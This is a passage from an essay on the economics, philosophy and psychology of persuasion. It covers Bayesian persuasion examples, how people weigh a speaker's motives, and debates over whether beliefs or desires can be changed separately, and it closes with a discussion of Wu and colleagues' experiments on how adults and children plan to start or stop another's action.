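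The same calculation works for Anne. As before, she values sending the parcel at 10 and the walk at −6, so she goes if she thinks the chance that the office is open is at least 0.6. She and her neighbour both put that chance at 0.5. If the neighbour reads the sign on the door and tells her whether the office is open, she will go on 50 per cent of mornings. Suppose the neighbour instead checks only whether the lights are on and tells her that. They are on whenever the office is open and, because of the cleaners, on two thirds of the mornings when it is closed. When Anne hears that the lights are on, she puts the chance that the office is open at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6, so she goes. This happens on 83 per cent of mornings.

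Honest information also has limited power to stop people from acting. Suppose a persuader wants Anne to stay at home, but she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the office is open and will stay only if that falls to 60 per cent. The office is closed on 10 mornings out of 100. The persuader can give her the same information on those 10 mornings and on at most 15 when the office is open, so she stays at home at most 25 per cent of the time. She would also stay if she stopped believing that the office is likely to be open, but she has good grounds for that belief and won't drop it just because someone asks. The persuader could keep her at home every time by posting her parcel for her.

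These limits assume that the persuader and the target start with the same estimate. If Anne wrongly thinks the office is almost certainly closed, a neighbour who has just walked past the open door can expect to change her mind by telling her it is open. When the truth supports the persuader's case in this way, the persuader doesn't need a deliberately imperfect test.

Sometimes the persuader does best by saying nothing. If the judge initially put the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more, she would convict everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor could not improve on that, as the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes.

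Silence can also be best when the target responds gradually. Suppose a donor gives a charity £100 multiplied by the probability that it is well run. At a probability of 0.5, she gives £50. A conclusive audit would bring in either £100 or nothing, which is still £50 on average. If the charity needs £50 to stay open and has little use for more, it should not commission the audit. Its payoff is a concave function of the donor's belief, meaning that the graph bends downwards, so a gamble between two beliefs is worth less to the charity than the average belief held for certain. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that disclosing nothing is always optimal when the persuader's payoff has this shape. When the graph bends upwards, full disclosure is optimal.

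In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a politician sets a policy between 0 and 1 at her best estimate of ω, the policy that is best for society. A lobbyist wants the policy to be αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed position above 1 and α is the weight he gives to the social good. If α is more than a half, he should pay for a study that reveals everything, and if it is less than a half, he should not pay for one at all. The value of ω* doesn't affect this choice, because he can't raise the politician's estimate on average, so wanting a higher policy gives him no reason to inform her or to withhold information. Yet industry-funded studies often favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort the results, or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example.

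A persuader could avoid the ceiling on convictions by changing the judge's desires. If she came to care less about convicting innocent people, so that a 0.3 probability of guilt was enough, she would convict every defendant without an investigation. If she came to care more and required 0.9, even the best investigation would bring the conviction rate to only 33 per cent.

### A target who suspects the persuader's motives

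The judge in the example knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction, but this doesn't matter because he has to report what he finds. If he could say "guilty" or "innocent" regardless of his findings, she would have no reason to listen. If she convicted whenever he said "guilty", he would always say it, and the word would carry no information. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) confirms that without a binding commitment the judge ignores the prosecutor, and his conviction rate falls from 60 per cent to zero.

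Some institutions provide such a commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that the prosecutor could withhold some results and do just as well, as long as the judge knew which investigation he had run and could verify what he reported. But someone who merely tells Anne that the office is open can usually offer neither a commitment nor a way to verify the claim. For persuaders without commitment, the 60 per cent is an upper bound, because no other rules of communication would let the prosecutor do better.

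People seem to consider a speaker's motives when judging advice. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) presents a model in which a speaker gives weight λ to the listener's interests and 1 − λ to their own. If λ is low and the speaker earns a large bonus, the bonus is enough to explain the recommendation, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the product is good. In one scenario from an experiment with 626 American adults, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommended a credit card for a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants thought less of the card as the bonus rose, but the drop was smaller when they thought the speaker cared about them. When both sides shared the pay-off, a larger incentive increased trust.

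Watson and Morgan found something similar in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information*. In their two-player online task, a competitive incentive encouraged dishonest advice and reduced its influence.

Suspicion is less reliable in other settings. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) found that incentives made people less truthful when they knew the political party of the person they were messaging. Recipients didn't adjust for this in their beliefs or in their judgments of how truthful the senders were. In the credit card scenario, participants saw the bonus change from one question to the next, which may have made it hard to ignore.

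Thaler favors the explanation that the senders expected recipients to believe whatever suited the recipients' own politics, and chose messages accordingly. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) models such a target, who weighs the pleasure of believing something against the discomfort of departing from the evidence. The rule that beliefs can't shift on average doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't follow Bayes's rule. A persuader could therefore raise her average belief in something she hopes is true.

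### A persuader who misjudges the target

The prosecutor also has to know exactly how much evidence the judge requires. Suppose he thinks she will convict if the probability of guilt is 0.5, but she requires 0.6. He designs an investigation in which half of the people it points to are guilty, and she acquits them all. Robertson similarly finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates how averse a judge is to losses.

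A prosecutor who knew he was unsure of the judge's threshold could allow for it. An investigation that aimed at 0.6 would win convictions in 50 per cent of cases, whichever threshold the judge had. If the two thresholds were equally likely, aiming at 0.5 would win convictions in only 30 per cent of cases on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method can handle this kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't help a persuader who is confident about the threshold but wrong.

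Asking people what they think can reveal their opinions more accurately than imagining their perspective. In the last of the 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Predictors who used whatever strategy they liked got an average of 4.90 exactly right, while random guessing would have given about 2.9. Those who first spent five minutes imagining a day in their partner's life got 3.95, although most people in an earlier survey had expected this kind of exercise to help. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.60.

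Predicting someone's exact answer on a seven-point scale is hard, and a persuader usually needs only a rough idea of what the target thinks. But the correlation between predicted and actual answers also rose from 0.50 to 0.81 among partners who had asked about every statement. Partners who had asked about only half of the statements improved only on that half, so a persuader who asks Anne about the opening hours may learn little about whether she wants to send anything.

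Participants thought they had got 13.71 answers right on average, but they had actually got 6.20, and they were about equally confident whether or not they had asked. Overconfidence like this makes it easy to underrate the value of asking. In the earlier example, a persuader who felt 90 per cent sure of what Anne lacked would expect asking to add only 8 percentage points to the chance of success. If the persuader was right only 60 per cent of the time, asking would add 32.

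People also misjudge groups. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed studies that recorded 434 perceptions of what other people think, do or are like. They counted an answer as correct if it came within half a standard deviation of the truth. In the main analysis, only 20 per cent of the perceptions were ones that more than half of respondents got right. The errors were larger for groups that respondents did not belong to, and respondents' views of what others thought tended to follow their own opinions. A persuader who asks "what would convince me?" may therefore choose an argument that suits the persuader better than the audience.

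Besides knowing what people believe now, the persuader has to judge how far those beliefs will move. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, asked 795 Americans to forecast how news articles about climate change would affect readers who were sceptical of it. People who supported climate action expected no effect, and sceptics expected the articles to backfire. When 1,000 sceptics then read either one of the articles or an unrelated one, the climate articles raised their concern by more than 0.2 standard deviations. A persuader who trusted the forecasts would have given up on a belief that could be changed. However, donations and willingness to adopt climate-friendly habits did not change overall, as one would expect if many of these readers also lacked the desire to act.

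Forecasters can also be too optimistic. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and members of the public predicted how well seven messages would encourage Democrats and Republicans to wear masks. All three groups overestimated the effects, though the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the public. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political professionals and members of the public to predict which of 172 campaign messages would persuade people. The professionals were no more accurate than the public, and both groups did barely better than chance. If a campaign can afford to test several messages on small samples, the results will probably be a better guide than an expert's opinion.

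## Whether a belief or a desire can be changed on its own

Choosing whether to change Anne's beliefs or her desires makes sense only if a persuader can change one without changing the other. Philosophers have given several reasons to doubt that this is possible, and some matter more to a persuader than others.

### Whether a belief can move someone by itself

Suppose Anne has no thought of posting anything until a neighbour convinces her that she ought to send something to a sick friend. If she then sets off for the post office, it isn't obvious whether the neighbour changed a belief, a desire or both.

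Followers of Hume say that motivation always involves a desire. The best-known modern argument for this is in Michael Smith's 1987 article "The Humean Theory of Motivation". It relies on a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call direction of fit and often illustrate with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should put back the margarine. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they should fit the world, and desires are like the shopper's because we act to make the world fit them.

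Smith distinguished beliefs from desires by how they tend to behave. Anne's belief that the office is open tends to disappear when she sees that it is shut. Her desire for her friend to have a parcel tends to last when she learns that he has none, and it disposes her to send one. Smith then argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and that such a state is a desire. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff describes a similar picture, in which the right belief and desire together are a complete reason to refuel a lawnmower, without any other mental state.

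In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that a desire is present whenever someone acts on purpose, but denied that it always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, arise without reasoning, while others result from thinking about reasons. If Anne realises that she will need Italian next month, this can lead her to take lessons now. Saying that she wants to take lessons adds little to the explanation, because the want results from what she realised.

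John McDowell argued in 1978 that a kind person sees another's situation in a way that already includes a reason to help, and that nobody could see it in quite that way without being moved. T. M. Scanlon held in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that to have a desire, in the most familiar sense, is to have one's attention keep returning to considerations that seem to favour something. He used Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he finds, though he doesn't want to hear anything. The urge has the direction of fit of a desire, but it gives the man no apparent reason to turn on a radio.

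Smith's argument shows at most that Anne has a desire by the time she sets off, not that she had one before the neighbour spoke or that a new desire has to grow out of an old one. Smith later held that a rational person who comes to believe she has good reason to do something will come to want to do it. All four philosophers could therefore agree that the neighbour got Anne out of the house by changing what she believed. Hume and Nagel would still disagree about a person who cares about nothing to which the new belief is relevant. On Hume's view she would stay at home, but on Nagel's the belief could still get her to go out.

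It is hard to think of an observation that would settle this. If Anne goes, a Humean can say she already cared about her friend, or about doing what she ought, and if she doesn't go, an opponent can say she wasn't really convinced. People with depression come closest to a test case, because many of them still believe what they always did about what they ought to do but no longer feel moved to do it. McDowell could reply that depression clouds how they see their situation, and Nagel that it interferes with their reasoning. Both replies imply that getting someone to agree that they ought to do something may not be enough to get them to do it.

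The dispute makes little difference to a persuader, since nearly everyone cares about something. It doesn't reduce the number of changes needed either. If Anne also thinks the office is shut, she won't go unless she learns both that it is open and that she ought to send something, even though both changes are now changes in belief.

Psychologists have asked the more practical question of when beliefs affect behaviour at all. Burgoyne (2025), in *Beliefs, Behaviors, and the Inferences That Bind Them*, comments on a model by Granados Samayoa and Albarracín in which the effect depends on a "belief-to-behavior inference". Anne may accept that her friend would enjoy a parcel but never conclude that she should send one. The persuader then has to supply that conclusion, although none of Anne's beliefs about the parcel was wrong.

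Anne may also have made up her mind already. Michael Bratman's planning theory, one of three accounts of agency that Ally examines in *Action, Reason and Will*, adds intentions to beliefs and desires and treats them as parts of plans that people use to coordinate what they do. If Anne decided last night to go at ten, she may not weigh the matter again at breakfast, so a good reason to stay at home could fail because she isn't considering the question. Robert Audi's older account doesn't need a third state. Mintoff explains that it implies that someone who forms an intention to do something comes to want to do it more than anything else. He doubts that such accounts can explain how intentions make actions rational. Whichever account is right, it seems sensible to ask Anne whether she is still going before offering her the reason to stay.

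### Wants that depend on beliefs

So far, posting Anne's parcel for her has been the standard example of removing her desire to go. But it works only if she finds out. If her husband posted the parcel last night and forgot to mention it, she will put on her coat at ten as usual, unless she looks for the parcel first. Once she finds out, she stays at home because she believes the parcel is already on its way, though she still wants her friend to have it.

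Her desire to go is instrumental, and its strength depends partly on what she believes. A simple way to write this is

value of going = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | going) × V(outcome),

where P(outcome | going) is how likely she thinks it is that going will bring about the outcome, and V(outcome) is how much she values that outcome for its own sake. Only V represents intrinsic desires. A persuader who changes any of the probabilities changes how much she wants to go, but does so by changing a belief.

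Suppose Anne cares only about her friend's pleasure, which is worth 20 to her, and thinks there is an even chance that the parcel will please him. Sending it is then worth 10. If there is also an even chance that the office is open, going is worth 5, which is less than the effort of 6, so she stays at home. Then someone who knows the friend well tells her that he would love the parcel, and she raises her estimate to 80 per cent. Sending it is now worth 16 and going is worth 8, so she goes. Nothing she wants for its own sake has changed, although both she and anyone watching would say that she has become keener to send the parcel.

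Sending the parcel can't be worth more than 20 to her, however good the news about her friend's tastes. Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit on shifting a rational person's average belief also applies here. Someone who posts the parcel avoids this limit by changing the facts and then reporting them truthfully.

Changing an instrumental desire may also leave people free to get what they want in another way. Eronen's *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* describes Jim, who wants coffee and believes there is a pot in the kitchen. If he comes to believe the pot is empty, he will probably go to the cafeteria instead. Changing his belief would then be enough to keep him out of the kitchen, but not to make him drink less coffee.

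To achieve the second aim, a persuader would have to make Jim like coffee less or satisfy his desire for it. Wu and colleagues think it is intuitively and philosophically hard to change people's desires except by changing associated beliefs. In their experiments, they changed what an animal wanted at the moment by adding or removing a snack it liked better, without changing its preferences. They suggest that future research could use satiation instead. Someone who has just eaten two ice creams is unlikely to want a third, whatever she believes about where to buy one. But satiation wears off, and it works better on appetites than on other desires. For example, Anne doesn't stop caring about her friend because he has had a nice week. Drugs and conditioning can also change what people want.

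Experience is harder to classify. A person who has never eaten Lebanese food may try it and want it again. If she liked it at the first mouthful, she may have discovered that it has flavours she always enjoyed, which is a change of belief. If she disliked it at first and came to like it by the tenth visit, it seems more natural to say that she has acquired a new desire. In both cases, the persuader gets her to eat the food. Describing it to her might produce the belief that other people like it, but could hardly produce an acquired taste.

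Whether argument can create an intrinsic desire depends on whether Hume or Nagel was right. Nagel thought that someone who recognises that other people are as real as she is can see their pain as a reason to act, without first wanting to help them. If he was right, a persuader could give Anne a new concern for a stranger by argument alone. If Hume was right, the argument would have to appeal to something she already cares about, such as fairness, though in practice a persuader would probably mention fairness in either case.

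Changing what someone wants is therefore often a matter of changing what they believe. The asymmetry between starting and stopping an action remains, because it requires only that the action depend on two conditions, neither of which is enough alone. Two beliefs, such as "the office is open" and "sending this will please him", meet that requirement as well as a belief and an intrinsic desire would. In practice, someone who finds Anne unwilling to go need not try to change her character. It may be enough to ask what she thinks would happen if she went.

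### Remarks that change several things at once

Even where a belief and a desire are distinct, a persuader may be unable to change only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions, from James Woodward's work, for a clean intervention. Applied to Anne's belief that the office is open, they are:

1. The intervention alone determines whether she has the belief.
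2. It doesn't affect whether she goes by any route that bypasses the belief.
3. It doesn't result from something that affects whether she goes by another route.
4. It leaves all the other causes of her going as they were.

A neighbour who calls round to tell her the opening hours breaks the second condition if the visit also cheers her up enough to go out. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes several variables when it was meant to change only one. The encyclopedia's example is a drug that has no effect on a disease, although patients who receive it recover faster because of the placebo effect. A neighbour who mentions the hours only to people who already have their coats on breaks the third condition.

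Wu and colleagues' remark about the ice cream truck at the park is fat-handed, since it can change both a want and a belief. Suppose that 100 people live near the park, that 10 of them know about the truck and 30 want ice cream, and that only those with both the knowledge and the want will go. After everyone has heard the remark, 90 know about the truck and 60 want ice cream. If the knowledge and the want are independent of each other, the numbers who go are:

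| | 30 want ice cream | 60 want ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| 10 know about the truck | 3 go | 6 go |
| 90 know about the truck | 27 go | 54 go |

The remark raises the number of people in the neighbourhood who go to the park from 3 to 54. Spreading the knowledge alone would have added 24 people, and spreading the desire alone would have added 3. The other 24 go only because both changes happened together. A researcher who overlooked the change in desire would see that 80 more people knew about the truck and 51 more went, and would conclude that learning about it sends 64 per cent of people to the park. The true figure, with desire unchanged, is 30 per cent.

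The mixture of changed beliefs and desires doesn't matter to someone who only wants a crowd in the park, but it does matter to someone who wants to repeat the success with something else. Suppose the council announces that a recycling lorry is at the park. The announcement informs 80 more people, as before, but makes nobody want to recycle. If 30 per cent of the residents have something to get rid of, 24 more people will turn up, less than half of the 51 we might have expected from the ice cream figures. The mixture also matters to anyone who tries to undo the effect. News that the ice cream truck has left corrects the belief, but a child who now wants an ice cream may ask to go to the shop.

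Combining interventions can separate the effects. Woodward, in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, counts one variable as a direct cause of another if changing the first would change the second while separate interventions hold everything else fixed. His example is the contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of thrombosis directly but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled out, experimenters who only gave people the pill would find no difference. They would find the direct effect only if they also held pregnancy fixed. The effects of a message can cancel out in a similar way. Telling Anne that the post office is open late because of the crowds may strengthen her belief that it is open but weaken her wish to go.

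In the park, a researcher could first show everybody a picture of an ice cream, and then tell a random half where the truck is. If the picture makes 60 in every 100 people want one, about 54 in 100 of those told will go to the truck, compared with about 6 in 100 of the others. Telling people where the truck is now adds 48 people per 100, twice as many as when only 30 in 100 wanted ice cream. The effect of the belief depends on how many people have the desire, so even a clean experiment doesn't yield a single number for it.

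Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, is pessimistic about such remedies. He argues that psychological interventions are likely to be "soft" as well as fat-handed, and that no conceptual tools exist for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. A soft intervention changes a variable while its other causes continue to affect it. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* gives the example of an experiment that uses a video to make people anxious. The participants all watch the same video, but they start with different levels of anxiety and react differently, so their anxiety still differs afterwards. Likewise, an announcement about the post office leaves a trusting listener certain and a sceptical one in some doubt.

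A therapy for people who hear voices is an example of the problem. *The Role of Verbal Auditory Hallucinations* discusses the COMMAND trial, which used cognitive therapy to stop people from obeying voices that tell them to do harm. According to the theory behind the therapy, people obey because they believe the voice is all-powerful, all-knowing and malevolent. The trial's success supports the idea that such beliefs cause harmful obedience, but the therapy works on all three at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered. A therapist with one patient may not mind, but someone who wants to shorten the therapy would need to know which beliefs to work on.

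Some interventions are ambiguous even about the variable they target. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* uses the example of total cholesterol, which combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. Two people with the same total can face very different risks, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't describe a single intervention. "Make Anne keener to go out" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean making her lonely or making her curious, and a lonely person might be satisfied with a phone call instead.

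Eronen's claim that no tools exist seems logically too strong. If several messages change beliefs and desires in different proportions, and a researcher can measure both, comparing the messages can help to separate the effects, as the ice cream figures illustrate. But beliefs and desires are hard to measure. Eronen (2024) argues in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* that a questionnaire validly measures a state only if that state causes the answers, and that many psychological terms cover several different states. For example, patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their minds go blank, that unwelcome thoughts interrupt them or that they drift off the subject. Similarly, someone who ticks "I want to go to the park" might be craving ice cream or bored. Much of Eronen's objection therefore still holds for researchers.

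Eronen also argues that researchers can realistically hold other factors fixed only for groups, and that findings about groups don't justify conclusions about individuals. If a remark brings 20 more people in every 100 to the park, it may have attracted 20 and deterred nobody, or attracted 35 and deterred 15 who dislike queues. The total doesn't show how the remark would affect Anne. Someone who knows her can ask her, or make the remark and see what she does.

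In *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Eronen is more confident that experiments can single out a belief. Participants watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat and are later told that the hat was red. Many then report a red hat. Eronen regards the false information as an intervention on a specific belief, and thinks that random assignment and large groups can deal with other influences. The example is favourable because believing that the hat was red leads almost directly to saying so. Even here, some participants may say "red" because they trust the experimenter more than their own memory, or want to be agreeable. When a remark about ice cream leads to a walk to the park, there are many more ways for something other than the intended belief to make a difference.

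### Giving reasons and bypassing them

Woodward's first condition requires an intervention to take complete control of the variable it changes. Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, asks how reasons can be causes on such an account. The difficulty he found, as Kaiserman (2018) describes it in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, is that if interventions have to be "surgical", intervening on a mental state means suspending the person's own rational control over it.

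Anne believes that the office is open because she has seen the sign, and she would change her mind if she saw that the windows were dark. A surgical intervention would cut the connection between her belief and her evidence. She would believe that the office was closed whatever she had seen or remembered, as if a hypnotist had put the idea into her head. Her behavior might then reveal little about how the same belief works in someone who is thinking normally. Telling her that the office is closed would be quite different, because she could ask how the speaker knows.

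Kaiserman replied that the difficulty isn't unique to minds, and proposed a weaker requirement in place of the surgical one. A cyclist's speed normally depends on how hard she pedals. If something set her speed to 30 kilometres an hour however hard she pedalled, she might fall off, but her fall wouldn't be evidence about the effects of ordinary cycling at that speed. Nobody concludes from this that speed has no effects, or that studying it requires a special theory of causation for cyclists.

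Another response is to stop asking how the change comes about and simply suppose that a variable has a new value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "setting" intervention. Its supplement *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* reports Alexander Reutlinger's argument that such a supposition, understood as a small miracle, does everything that Woodward's conditions do. "If Anne believed the office was closed, she would stay at home" can then be true even if nobody could ever give her that belief on its own. This seems a good account of what it means to say that beliefs cause actions, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular belief does.

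Experimenters avoid the problem by intervening on what people hear. They can toss a coin to decide whether Anne receives a message about the opening hours, which meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention on the message quite well. The coin toss doesn't determine what she believes, and her reasoning remains part of the process that leads from the message to the action. Campbell's argument therefore matters for how to define an intervention on a belief, but hardly at all for using the causal model as a guide to what to say.

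A persuader has little control over what a listener concludes. Told that the office is closed, Anne may remember seeing the lights on and doubt the speaker, or she may believe it and walk to the next village. If she hears that it has closed for lunch, she will probably go at two. Because she reasons about what she hears, giving her one new belief usually changes others. Giving her good reasons is therefore as fat-handed as the ice cream remark if the aim is to change one belief alone. Bypassing her reasoning would not isolate the change much better. If a hypnotist made her believe that the office was closed but left her with a clear memory of the open door, she might drop the belief as soon as she thought about it.

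A persuader could try to predict how someone will reason by imagining himself in her place. Campbell's later book makes this kind of imaginative understanding central to how we know about mental causes, and a review, *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell* (2023), calls its picture of mental causation original and intriguing. Imagination may well be how people make sense of an action they have just seen, but it works less well for finding out what someone thinks. It made the couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment worse at predicting each other's opinions.

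Whether influence works through a person's reasoning or bypasses it also matters morally. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* argues that people have a right to form their attitudes in the light of reasons. On this view, giving Anne an argument for staying at home respects the right, and secretly giving her a drug that ends her interest in going out violates it. But Crutchfield argues in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying* that the technologies that worry defenders of such rights don't differ in any relevant way from ordinary, frequent intrusions on the mind, and that strongly protecting one person's freedom of thought would limit other people's use of theirs. A baker who leaves the door open changes what passers-by want without offering them a reason. It would be odd to say that he violates their rights, so anyone who objects to all non-rational influence has to explain why some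 of it is too slight to count.

Deception fits the distinction badly. When Grace tells Harold the lie about free t-shirts, in Ho and colleagues' example, he reasons correctly, and she relies on his doing so. Most people would still call the lie a manipulation, though a kindly one, because the reason she gives him is false. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor reports nothing false, but he designs his investigation to get as many convictions as he can. An influence that works through reasoning is therefore not necessarily fair.

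Bypassing someone's reasoning isn't always against their interests, either. In *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, Gertler uses the case of a thinker who struggles to bring a belief into line with her reasons to challenge the view that exercising rational agency is what makes our attitudes truly our own. Suppose Anne has every reason to think that the dog outside the post office is harmless, but can't stop believing that it will bite her. More evidence is unlikely to help. A friend who chats to her about something else until they are past the dog gives her no reason to go in, but helps her do what her reasons already support.

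The method matters in practice even to a persuader with no scruples, because the effects end under different conditions. If Anne stays at home because she has good reason to think that the office is closed, she will go once she learns that it has reopened. If she stays at home because of a sedative, she will go when it wears off, whether or not the office is open. If she stays at home because a neighbour lied that the office was closed, she will stop believing the lie as soon as she sees the open door, and she may not believe that neighbour next time.

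## How adults and children choose to change what others do

If people think that an action needs both a belief and a desire, they should use different strategies to get someone to act than to stop someone from acting. Wu and colleagues tested this with cartoons about animals that like one snack and love another, such as a monkey that likes grapes but loves bananas. The viewer had to get the animal either to go to a particular place, such as a chair, or to leave it.

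### Grapes, bananas and a chair

When the aim was to get the monkey to the chair, the story began with bananas in a basket elsewhere and no grapes on the chair. Putting grapes on the chair would let the monkey know there was food there, and taking the bananas away would make it want grapes. Wu and colleagues therefore treated moving the grapes as changing the monkey's belief and moving the bananas as changing its desire. When the aim was to get the monkey off the chair, the monkey began on the chair with the grapes. Taking the grapes away would change its belief, and putting bananas in the basket would end its desire for grapes.

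| | No bananas in the basket | Bananas in the basket |
|---|---|---|
| **Grapes on the chair** | Monkey on the chair | Monkey at the basket |
| **No grapes on the chair** | No snack in either place | Monkey at the basket |

The monkey has a reason to be on the chair in only one of these four cases. To get the monkey onto the chair, the viewer starts from the bottom right of the table and has to change both snacks. To get it off, the viewer starts from the top left and has to change only one snack, because changing either removes the monkey's reason to stay.

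Participants chose between two characters' plans instead of coming up with their own. Bert always said that they had to do two things, while Ernie always said that one was enough and proposed changing either the belief or the desire. A warm-up had explained that some results need only one action and others need two. For example, either ringing the doorbell or knocking is enough to bring someone to the door, but baking cookies takes both turning on the oven and putting the cookies in. Each participant then saw four stories, two about starting an action and two about stopping one, and sided with Bert or Ernie in each.

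| Age group | Participants | Chose both changes to start an action | Chose both changes to stop an action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 80 | 89% | 53% | 36 points |
| 8 to 10 | 42 | 94% | 63% | 31 points |
| 5 to 7 | 42 | 78% | 74% | 4 points |

Adults and older children chose both changes more often when they wanted to start an action than when they wanted to stop one. Younger children chose both about equally often for the two aims, and their 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. When Wu and colleagues analysed all the children together, the difference between starting and stopping grew with age.

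So people from about the age of eight distinguish between starting an action and stopping one, but about half the adults still chose both changes to stop an action. That figure would have been close to zero if they had all thought that one change was enough and had seen no point in making another.

The adults weren't all guessing, although 53 per cent is also about what guessing would produce, because their answers depended on which change Ernie proposed. When he proposed changing only the belief, 64 per cent sided with Bert and chose both changes, compared with 42 per cent when he proposed changing only the desire. The corresponding figures were 82 and 45 per cent for the older children, and 83 and 62 per cent for the younger ones.

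Most of the older children's shift towards a single change therefore came from the stories in which Ernie proposed changing the desire. When the goal was to start an action, 94 per cent of these children chose both changes. The share choosing both was 49 points lower in those stories, but only 12 points lower when he proposed changing the belief. Among adults, the drops were 47 and 25 points.

Bananas in the basket give the monkey somewhere to go, whereas a monkey that has lost its grapes may just stay where it is. Wu and colleagues offer this explanation, so the result doesn't show that people generally find desires a better target than beliefs. They suggest that future experiments should change the belief and the desire without giving the animal something else to do. They also acknowledge that moving the bananas changes the monkey's belief about whether there are bananas in the basket,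 but they count this as a change of desire because the monkey's beliefs about the grapes stay the same.

### Why so many people chose both

Making both changes is sensible when each is easy but might fail, but Bert and Ernie were making claims about what was necessary. A viewer who took Bert literally would be wrong to agree with him about stopping an action, however easy the second change was. We can't tell from the choices alone whether participants were judging what was true or picking the safer plan. Charging them for each change would help separate these explanations, because someone who was sure that one change would work would have no reason to pay for two.

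The warm-up may also have made the task easier. Participants learned from it that some problems need one action and others need two, so they didn't have to come up with the distinction themselves, but they still had to work out which kind of problem each story was. The warm-up also makes the younger children's result more informative. Wu and colleagues included only children who had answered practice questions correctly, so those aged five to seven apparently understood the distinction in simple cases but failed to apply it to the animals.

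People who choose between two ready-made plans don't have to think of what to say, which is a large part of persuasion. Moore and colleagues similarly criticize persuasion tasks for children, which often offer only a few options and are too simple to reveal meaningful differences between adults.

All the stories about starting an action also began with both the belief and the desire missing. Participants could have done well by always choosing two changes to start an action and one to stop it, without working out what the monkey would do. A story that began with an empty chair and an empty basket would test for this, because putting grapes on the chair would be enough to bring the monkey over, and someone following the rule would choose an unnecessary second change.

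No direct replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026. The adult result is large enough that it would probably replicate with the same cartoons. It is less clear whether it would replicate with different ones, because so much of it depended on the bananas.

### What younger children predict

Although five-year-olds can usually predict where Sally will look for her marble, children of up to seven did poorly with the monkey. Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, the Sally story requires a child to track one belief and one desire, whereas here the child has to consider what the monkey believes and wants now and what it would believe and want after each plan. Second, the child has to compare the results of two plans to choose between them.

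To find out whether comparing plans was the problem, Wu and colleagues tested another 42 children aged five to seven. Ernie proposed a single plan, which changed the belief, the desire or both, and the child said whether it would work. The children thought changing only the belief or only the desire was more likely to stop an action than to start one, as the causal model implies. But they didn't think changing both was more likely to start an action than changing one. Wu and colleagues speculate that children of this age struggle to imagine a belief and a desire changing at once.

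Alternatively, the children may have thought mainly about bananas, the snack the monkey loved. A child who follows only the bananas will expect the monkey to leave the chair when bananas appear in the basket. But if someone takes the bananas away, that child has no particular reason to expect the monkey on the chair, whether or not there are grapes on it. This would produce both results. If it is right, the children should also have trusted a change to the bananas much more than a change to the grapes when the aim was to stop the monkey from staying. Wu and colleagues' main comparison can't test this because it combined the two kinds of single change.

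### Reasons without mental causes

The table of grapes and bananas includes nothing about what the monkey believes or wants. Someone could have answered every question correctly by assuming that monkeys go to the best available snack, because the monkey's beliefs in these stories always match the facts.

Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, argue that people ordinarily understand actions in much this way. They call their account teleology because it explains an action by the good it would achieve. According to the causal theory of mind, people explain a hungry colleague's walk to the cafeteria by saying that she wants food and believes the cafeteria has some. On Perner and colleagues' account, people explain it by the facts that it would be good for her to eat and that there is food in the cafeteria. Together these facts give her a good reason to go, and people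 expect others to do what they have good reason to do if they are able to. If she has just had a knee operation and can't walk, nobody expects her to go, but her hunger gives a friend a reason to fetch her something.

Perner and colleagues think that children under about four understand actions only in terms of the actual facts, so they expect Sally to look in the box, where the marble is. Older children and adults can also take another person's perspective by asking what would be reasonable if the facts were as that person believes. If the marble were still in the basket, as Sally believes, she would have good reason to look there, so they expect her to look there.

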